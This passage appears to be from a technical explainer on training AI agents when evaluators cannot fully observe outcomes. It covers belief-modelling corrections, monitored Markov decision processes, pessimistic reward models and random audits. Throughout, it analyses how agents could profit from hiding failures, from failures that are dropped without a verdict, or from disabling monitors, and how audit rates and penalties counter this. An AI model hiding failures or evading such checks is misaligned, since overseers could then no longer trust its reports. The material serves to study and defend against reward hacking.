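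This works only if the model represents "the file is saved" the same way whether it infers this from a title bar or reads it directly, and if it is as uncertain as the evaluator when the screenshot is inconclusive. When evaluators also lack skill, the model has to imitate their misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it, but they admit that a model told to imitate someone may change its answers without changing its internal activity. They describe the proposal as preliminary and report no experiments.

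### When the learner can't see the state either

The methods so far calculate the final reward from the full trajectory. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has only observations and actions, so it must estimate the state as well as the reward.

1. From past runs, the learner estimates how the hidden state changes after each action and how likely each observation is in each state.
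2. For every step of the runs that people compared, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate a belief b about the state.
3. It gives each step the expected reward Σ b(s) × r(s, a), where a is the action and the sum runs over all states s.
4. It chooses the rewards r whose totals best explain the comparisons.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs lets the learner distinguish histories that end in the same observation. A text editor's window may look identical before and after the save command, but the evaluator should be more confident afterwards that the file is on the disk.

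The theory assumes that evaluators choose according to the beliefs that the true model of the environment would produce, so their beliefs are correct while the learner's are approximate. The correction therefore doesn't address evaluators who misinterpret what they see. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, allow the evaluator to hold any beliefs, provided that the developer knows them.

The calculation also treats the agent's actions as given, which is appropriate if the agent sees only what is in the record. If the agent knew hidden facts, its actions would reveal something about them, and the right belief would depend on its policy. Two runs with the same observations and actions always receive the same reward, so this method can't penalise a failure that the record doesn't show.

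### Three sources of error

Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. It has three terms.

- The sampling error comes from having a limited number of comparisons, N, and falls roughly as 1/√N.
- The belief error comes from the learner's inexact model of the environment. It grows with the length of the run and with the average error in the learner's beliefs.
- The regularisation error comes from a stabilising term that the analysis needs when the comparisons provide little information about some part of the reward.

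With the paper's choice of regularisation, the second and third terms together shrink roughly as the square root of the belief error. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would cut the first term to about a tenth but barely change the other two. Cutting the belief error to a quarter would halve those two. Once the sampling error is small, the developer gains more from a better model of the environment than from more feedback.

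A small bound doesn't guarantee an accurate reward or rule out return ambiguity, because the bound gives little weight to any aspect of the reward that hardly varies between the compared runs. If an aspect never varies, even a completely wrong estimate of it adds no more than the third term allows.

The bound also weakens quickly for longer tasks, because a factor that multiplies its first two terms grows exponentially with the number of steps. With the constants from the paper's reward experiment, this factor is about 9.5 for runs of 10 steps but would be about 485 million for runs of 100. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but the theory guarantees little about an agent that takes 100 steps.

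### Does the hidden state forget its past?

An error in the learner's model affects every belief update, so the errors could accumulate. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out with a mixing condition,

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken from two different states, using the pair of states with the least overlap. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if some pair has no next state in common. κ_Φ is the same measure applied to the observations that different states produce. When the condition holds, the expected belief error is at most the error that a single step can add, divided by 1 − α. In the paper's four-state example, κ_P is 0.71, κ_Φ is 0.32 and α is about 0.88, so the expected belief error is at most about eight times the error that a single step can add.

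The condition requires the influence of past hidden states on the current one to fade fairly quickly, but many facts about computer tasks persist. If the agent waits for one step, a saved file stays saved and an unsaved file stays unsaved. These two states have no next state in common, so κ_P = 0 and α = 4 − 3κ_Φ, which is at least 1 whatever the observations are. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the file-editing example or most tasks whose results an application stores.

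The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work where the condition fails. Repeated observations of a persistent fact can correct an early mistake about it. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for environments that mix slowly or are nearly deterministic, and propose looking for weaker conditions.

The experiments tested the stages of the method separately, all on synthetic problems. The first compared beliefs calculated with a correct model and a slightly wrong one on the same 25-step histories. The gap between the beliefs rose at first and then levelled off, and was larger when the environment mixed more slowly. The second experiment estimated models of five environments, selected because they satisfied the theory's conditions. Each estimate started close to the correct parameters and went through 20 rounds of improvement using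 80,000 recorded runs, which reduced the median error to about 42% of its initial value.

In the third experiment, Zolnouri and Cayci added errors of a chosen size to the correct beliefs, rather than calculating beliefs from observations. They then fitted the reward to between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. More comparisons reduced the error in the learned reward, and larger belief errors generally increased it. This agrees with the bound, but no experiment covered every step from observations to a learned reward, and none involved people.

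### A hidden state inside the evaluator

The evaluator can also have a hidden state of their own. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model this case in *A theoretical framework for partially observed reward-states in RLHF*. According to Zolnouri and Cayci, the state of the environment is visible in that model, but the feedback also depends on an internal state of the evaluator that the learner can't observe. Lang and colleagues compare this internal state to a person's emotions, which change over time by their own rules, and note that their theory assumes the evaluator has no such state.

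For example, an evaluator who has just watched three failed runs may be irritated and rate the fourth lower than they otherwise would. They may know exactly what happened in that run, so a model of their beliefs about it wouldn't explain the lower rating. The learner has to track how earlier events affected the evaluator. Showing the evaluator the full state wouldn't help either, although it would solve the problem in the other models.

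### Unknown and varying beliefs

The main objection to all these corrections, as Lang and colleagues point out, is that real people's beliefs are unknown and differ from person to person. They respond with a robustness theorem. If the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity and the developer's model of them is only slightly wrong, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in the modelled beliefs. They also bound the regret of the resulting policy.

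However, the constant in this result can be large, depending on how close the evaluator's beliefs come to leaving an ambiguity. In the example with the early warning, the developer divided by 0.3, the difference between the evaluator's beliefs with and without the warning. The table shows what happens in each case if the developer gets this difference wrong by 0.06.

| True difference in belief | Difference the developer assumes | Inferred cost of discarding errors (true cost 5) |
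|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | −0.01 | −25 |

In the first row, the mistake does little harm. In the last row, the developer concludes that discarding errors is worth 25 points, and the correction trains the agent to discard them. The theorem applies only to sufficiently small errors, and an error of 0.06 is not small when the true difference is 0.05. The correction is safest when the evaluator's beliefs change a lot from one log to another.

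With covering, the model doesn't have to match the evaluator exactly, but Lang and Forré assume that it covers the evaluator perfectly and leave approximate covering to future work. Zolnouri and Cayci's results allow for errors in the learner's model but not in the evaluator's beliefs.

More ratings of the same kind won't necessarily reveal what evaluators believe. A difference of 1.5 between two expected returns could come from a belief difference of 0.3 and a cost of 5, or from a belief difference of 0.15 and a cost of 10. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a learner can't infer both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions. A developer could get separate evidence by asking evaluators what they think happened, such as how likely the agent is to have discarded any errors. This would take extra time, and people's stated beliefs might differ from the ones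 that guide their choices.

Using an average belief for everyone also causes errors when evaluators differ. Suppose the warning lowers half the evaluators' belief that a run was clean by 0.6 and doesn't affect the other half, so the average difference is still 0.3. The first group prefers the log without the warning 95% of the time, and the second group 50%. The combined figure is 73%, so the developer would infer a penalty of about 3.3 instead of 5. The sign is right in this case, but the penalty is a third too small. Modelling the two groups separately would recover the correct value.

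Evaluators may also change their beliefs during training as they learn what the agent tends to do, so the developer has to keep the belief model up to date. But the evaluators' beliefs don't have to be accurate. If the developer knows that evaluators are too trusting and has inferred their values correctly, an agent gains nothing by exploiting that trust, because its reward depends on what it actually did.

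Giving evaluators a full view of some runs is often simpler. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of these expensive evaluations with many cheap ones based on partial observations. In the installation example, an evaluator who could read the discarded messages would prefer the clean run about 99% of the time. A handful of such comparisons would show that discarding errors is bad, without any model of beliefs, but measuring how bad would take many more.

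## How should reward be set when success remains uncertain?

Even after inspecting the machine or modelling people's beliefs, an evaluator may have only a probability of success. Suppose it has examined all the available evidence from an attempt at the file-editing task and thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent saved the file. A saved file is worth 1 and an unsaved one 0. The evaluator could respond in five ways.

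| Rule | Reward for this attempt | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.7 | Anything that raises the evaluator's belief, whether better work or better-looking evidence |
| Pessimistic estimate | 0.5, if that is the lowest chance of success the evaluator finds plausible | Methods that leave clear evidence |
| No reward | 0 | Only methods that leave proof of success |
| Drop the attempt | None | Failing in ways that nobody can check |
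| Another look | 1 or 0, averaging 0.7 | Work that survives inspection |

Suppose the agent has a second method, which works 60% of the time and always shows clearly whether it worked. Expected reward favours the unclear method, by 0.7 to 0.6. That is the right choice if the evaluator's belief is accurate, but if the unclear method really works only 40% of the time, the agent loses a third of the successes it could have had. The pessimistic rule favours the clear method, by 0.6 to 0.5. Compared with using expected reward, this lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points if the evaluator's belief is accurate and raises it by 20 points if the unclear method works only 40% of the time. Giving no reward also favours the clear method, and would do so even if the clear method worked only 10% of the time. Another look identifies the better method in both cases, but makes evaluation more expensive.

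If the evaluator's beliefs are accurate for every kind of attempt, expected reward gives the agent no reason to make its work easier or harder to check. An agent that saves the file 70% of the time averages a reward of 0.7 whether or not it leaves proof. Pessimistic reward does give it a reason to leave proof, which is useful until the agent spends so much effort on proof that the work suffers, the overjustification described earlier.

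The effect of giving an uncertain attempt a reward of 0 depends on the scale. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the attempt is treated as a failure. If failure earns −1 instead, 0 is the expected reward for an attempt with an even chance of success.

### What happens when attempts drop out

Dropping unclear attempts changes which results the agent learns from, and can make training favour a worse method. Suppose method A succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and the evaluator can check them all. Method B succeeds in 50 of 100, but 25 of its failures leave too little evidence for a verdict. After the evaluator drops those 25, method B has 50 successes in 75 attempts, or 67%, so training favours it over method A.

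Dropping uncertain runs can also make a method look worse than it is. If a method succeeds 80 times in 100 but the evaluator can confirm only half of those successes, dropping the other 40 leaves 40 successes in 60 attempts, which is again 67%. In Sun and colleagues' OSWorld test, dropping the runs on which the verifier abstained would have lowered the measured success rate only from about 44% to 42%. But that agent hadn't trained against the verifier, so it had no chance to learn which failures go unchecked.

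In GRPO and similar algorithms, dropping an attempt has the same effect as giving it the average score of the rest. If the others average 0.6, a visible failure that scores 0 falls 0.6 below average, while a failure that the evaluator can't classify is dropped and receives no penalty. The incentive to hide failures therefore grows as the agent improves. Assigning 0 to unclear attempts removes this incentive but also penalizes successes that are hard to prove.

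### What another look is worth

When the evaluator can't tell whether a file was saved, expected reward gives saved and unsaved files the same score, such as 0.7. Checking again can show which attempts succeeded, so training can reinforce whatever they did differently. The value of the extra check depends on how often the agent will use what it learns.

Suppose the unclear method's true success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, and the clear method works 60% of the time. Without more information, the unclear method is the better choice because its expected success rate is 70%. A developer who learned the true rate would use the unclear method if it were 90% and the clear method if it were 50%, for an average of (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%. That is a gain of 0.05 successes per task, so if finding out meant giving up the equivalent of 2 successful tasks, the developer would recover the loss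 after 40 later tasks.

One look reveals one result, not the underlying rate, so the value of the first look depends on which further looks the developer would take. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees its reward only when it accepts a penalty, called a query cost. The paper reports that the long-term value of this information is intractable to compute even for multi-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, and proposes approximate rules instead. Longer tasks add another difficulty because a late reward may affect an early choice. In Early Fork, a test environment described in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), the agent should query every reward because they all bear on its decision at the start.

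### Rewards that exist but go unseen

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always observe its reward by accepting a penalty. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider a more general problem, in which the agent may be unable to observe its reward. Their example is a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody scolds it, but the spill is still bad. The robot shouldn't conclude that its actions don't matter when nobody is watching, or that breaking a sensor is a good way to avoid criticism.

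A monitored Markov decision process separates the task from the observation of its reward. The environment has states, actions and a reward r_e, as usual. The monitor has its own states (a sensor is on or off), its own actions (ask the owner) and its own reward r_m, which is often a cost. At each step the agent receives r_m and a signal that either reports the environment's reward or is blank. Its aim is to maximise the discounted sum of

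r_e + r_m

whether or not it sees r_e. The monitor affects what the agent learns about its reward, but never the reward itself. A verifier's abstention corresponds to a blank signal, and the developer who decides when to inspect takes over part of the agent's role.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the small coin. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button that turns monitoring on, and monitoring reduces its reward. In the paper's benchmarks, the large coin is worth 1 and the small one 0.1. The table uses those values and, for simplicity, a single penalty of 0.2 for monitoring.

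| Route | True return | Return if unseen rewards count as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Large coin, monitoring off | 1.0 | 0 |
| Large coin, monitoring on | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Small coin, monitoring off | 0.1 | 0 |
| Small coin, monitoring on | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The best policy is to leave monitoring off and collect the large coin, since the agent earns the reward without seeing it. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero would turn monitoring on every time and incur the penalty for it. If that penalty were 1.2, both monitored routes would have a negative return, and this agent would have no reason to collect either coin.

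The zero rule does more damage when the unseen reward is a penalty. One of the benchmark maps contains toxic clouds, each with a penalty of 10. With monitoring off, an agent using this rule would treat them as harmless.

The better approach is to learn from monitored steps what each action is worth in each state, then use those estimates when the monitor reports nothing. This works because the reward is the same whether or not it is observed. It also requires the monitor to be truthful, meaning it reports either the real reward or nothing. The guarantees below therefore cover missing rewards but not false positives.

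### Exploring when the reward may be hidden

An agent must see a reward before it can estimate it, and the usual way of encouraging exploration fails here. Many algorithms start with high estimates for every untried action. The agent tries the action with the highest estimate, lowers that estimate if the reward is smaller than expected, and moves on. In the corridor, an optimistic agent that hasn't pressed the button collects a coin but sees no reward, so its estimate stays high. It expects the same reward from both coins and keeps returning to the small one, which is closer. It never presses the button, because pressing it carries a known penalty and the agent's estimates are already high.

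Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the reward estimates. At each step t, their algorithm does the following.

1. It finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often, and calls its count N.
2. It computes log(t) / N.
3. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return.

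The agent reaches its target using a second set of estimates, which it learns from a signal that is 1 when it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees this signal, so it can keep exploring even when the reward is hidden.

The counts grow without limit, but the share of time spent exploring shrinks to zero. The proof bounds the expected share at step t by

(K × D / t) × (log(t) / threshold + 1)

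where K is the number of combinations and D is the most steps the agent needs, on average, to reach any of them. With 100 combinations, D = 10 and a threshold of 1, the bound says nothing after 10,000 steps, but after a million it limits exploration to about 1.5% of the time. The agent's behaviour then converges to the best policy, provided that it can reach every state and that some monitoring condition reveals each reward.

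The experiments included 100 training runs for each combination of map and monitor. The monitors included one that hid nonzero rewards half the time at random, one with a button, one with several experts of whom only one was available at a time, and one that required a correct sequence of penalized actions. The new method was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every condition. Optimism was the best method when the map was deterministic and rewards were always visible, but random hiding alone was enough to make it settle on worse policies. The maps were small enough for the algorithm to keep a count for every state, which isn't possible for an agent operating a desktop.

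### Rewards that nobody will ever see

Some rewards stay hidden under every condition, as when an agent copies a private document and leaves no trace. No amount of exploration can then identify the best policy. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose assuming the worst about such rewards. In their illustration, one action leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which. The agent should take the gold, which is the minimax-optimal choice because it does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

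The difficulty is that an agent can't tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to observe. If it assumes the worst too early, it will avoid the action and never find out. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some episodes it tries to maximise return and gives every reward it has never seen the minimum value. In others it ignores the task's rewards and tries to observe the missing ones. After n failed tries, its optimistic estimate of the chance of seeing a particular reward is

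1 − exp(−β / n)

With β = 3, this estimate falls from 95% after one failure to 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first upper bound on how long learning takes in these problems. With high probability, the policy is close to minimax-optimal on all but a finite number of steps. The bound on that number is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability of observing a reward. If a monitor works only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times what it would be for a monitor that always works. In a simpler problem, they show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

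They tested the algorithm on a map with a snake, gold bars, a treasure chest and some cells with a penalty of 10 that was always hidden. The algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. Providing the monitor's behavior in advance reduced the steps the algorithm needed by 30% on average. The 2024 method kept entering the cells with the hidden penalty. Across 48 benchmarks, including all the earlier ones, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on 5.

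The comparison is weakened by the fact that the researchers tuned the new algorithm by hand for each environment. They also note that the 2024 method would eventually learn to avoid the hidden cells if its initial estimates were pessimistic instead of random. The test also favoured pessimism, because the hidden rewards were as bad as the agent assumed. If one of those cells had held a high reward, an agent following the same rule would have missed it.

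This suggests looking further into the attempt with a 70% chance of success before assigning it a low reward. If another inspection might show whether it succeeded, assigning the lowest reward at once could permanently discourage the agent from using a good method. The case for a low reward is stronger if nothing will ever show whether the attempt succeeded, especially when failure would do a lot of harm.

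### Guessing from similar cases

Counting visits to each state is impossible in realistic environments. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use neural networks instead. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. In the first experiment, the robot can see its reward at any step by giving up 0.2.

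The robot that learned a reward model came close to the best possible return and soon stopped asking for monitoring. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero asked for it all the time, as expected from the corridor example. A third robot discarded every step with an unseen reward, the equivalent of dropping unclear attempts. It learned to ask for monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

In the next experiment, monitoring covered only the left half of the room. No method that treats each state separately could learn what to do in the right half, but the reward model generalized from the left, and the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never observed that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although its input encoded the two differently.

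Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this failure by dividing the reward model's squared error on unseen rewards by its squared error on seen ones. The ratio was about 1.00 without cacti and over 2 billion with them. The second ratio is so large because the model was almost perfect on the rewards it had seen, which is also when a developer would be most inclined to trust it. Calculating the ratio requires knowing the unseen rewards.

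### Pessimism from disagreement

One way to detect when a reward model is extrapolating is to train several models from different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar where they had plenty of data and differ where they are extrapolating. A pessimistic evaluator then uses the lowest prediction, or the average of the lowest few.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and improved the policy against the worst models in a random sample. Their "5-of-10" setting averages the five worst models out of ten, and "1-of-10" uses only the worst. This time the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had new kinds of plants. An ordinary plant had the code (1, 1, 0) and a cactus had (0, 1, 1).

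| Kind of plant | Waterings per episode, ordinary reward model | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, code (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New, code (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |

With pessimism, the robot watered ordinary plants more often and the new (1, 0, 0) plant about four fifths less, but it still watered the new plant about 0.8 times per episode. Using only the worst of ten models made almost no further difference, so the models probably agreed in most of the remaining cases. The researchers suggest that the ordinary reward model favoured the new plant because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's, which made it look like a "super-plant". Models trained on the same data could easily share that mistake.

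Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models score an unusual but possibly good attempt at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They all score a second attempt at 0.95, even though it left the file unsaved, because they learned from screenshots and the file looks finished. Pessimistically using the lowest score instead of the average widens the failed attempt's lead from 0.25 to 0.45. Adding a hundred more models trained on screenshots wouldn't help, but adding one evaluator that reads the disk would reduce the failed attempt's lowest score to 0.

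Language models used as judges may share even more blind spots than these networks did, particularly if the judges all have the same base model. The watering experiment also measured caution rather than return, and a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar plants whether or not they need water.

### How many random audits are enough?

A developer who can't fully inspect every attempt can inspect a random sample. Suppose an apparent success earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and an agent can produce a hidden failure that always looks like a success. The developer audits each attempt with probability p, and an audit always exposes a hidden failure, which then earns −L.

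1. The hidden failure earns 1 with probability 1 − p and −L with probability p, so its average reward is (1 − p) − pL = 1 − p(1 + L).
2. Honest work earns more when 0.6 > 1 − p(1 + L).
3. The audit probability must therefore exceed 0.4 / (1 + L).

With no extra penalty (L = 0), the developer has to audit more than 40% of apparent successes, but with L = 3, just over 10% is enough. For the modest training run discussed earlier, auditing at that rate would cut inspection from about 1,400 hours to at most about 140.

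Harder tasks need more frequent audits because honest work earns less on them. If honest work earns 0.3, the threshold audit rate for L = 3 rises from 10% to 17.5%. If audits detect only half of the hidden failures, they have to happen twice as often. The agent must also be unable to predict which attempts will be audited, since it could otherwise behave well only on those.

Rare audits work less well on an agent that learns only from experience than on Holmström's employee. Under the formula, a developer could save money by auditing very rarely and punishing very heavily, since with L = 99, a 1% audit rate brings the average reward for a hidden failure down to 0. But at that rate, an agent that produces 200 hidden failures has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of them is audited.

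Reward normalisation makes rare penalties even weaker. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the lowest score any attempt in a group of eight can receive is −√7, or about −2.65, however large L is. The table shows the audit rate at which hidden failures stop being advantageous, for groups with four hidden failures and four honest attempts that each receive a reward of 1 or 0.

| Cost of a discovered failure (L) | Plain rewards | Rewards divided by the group's standard deviation |
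|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | about 20% |
| 39 | 1% | about 17% |

With normalisation, even an unlimited penalty wouldn't bring the required rate much below 17% in this example. Developers who rely on audits should therefore either leave out the division or audit often with a moderate penalty.

Random audits can also correct an evaluator's beliefs, without anyone having to list the possible failures in advance. For each attempt, the developer starts with the evaluator's estimate. If an audit takes place, the developer adds the difference between the true result and the estimate, divided by the audit probability:

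reward = estimate + (true result − estimate) / p

Take the attempt that the evaluator thinks is 70% likely to have succeeded, with p = 10%. Without an audit it earns 0.7. An audited success earns 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.1 = 3.7, and an audited failure earns 0.7 − 0.7 / 0.1 = −6.3. If such attempts really succeed 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.7. If they succeed only 30% of the time, the average is

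0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 3.7 − 0.7 × 6.3) = 0.30

so the reward is right on average even though the estimate was badly wrong. A hidden failure that the evaluator is sure succeeded earns 1 without an audit and −9 with one, for an average of 0, which is its true value.

The correction adds noise. For that hidden failure, the reward's variance is 9, compared with 0.24 for an honest attempt that succeeds 60% of the time, so the agent needs many more attempts to learn from the corrected reward. A better estimate reduces the noise because the corrections are then smaller. The method also works for attempts on which a verifier abstains, if a random tenth of them get a full inspection, and it avoids the bias that comes from dropping those attempts. But it can't help with failures that even a full inspection would miss. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would also distort these averages.
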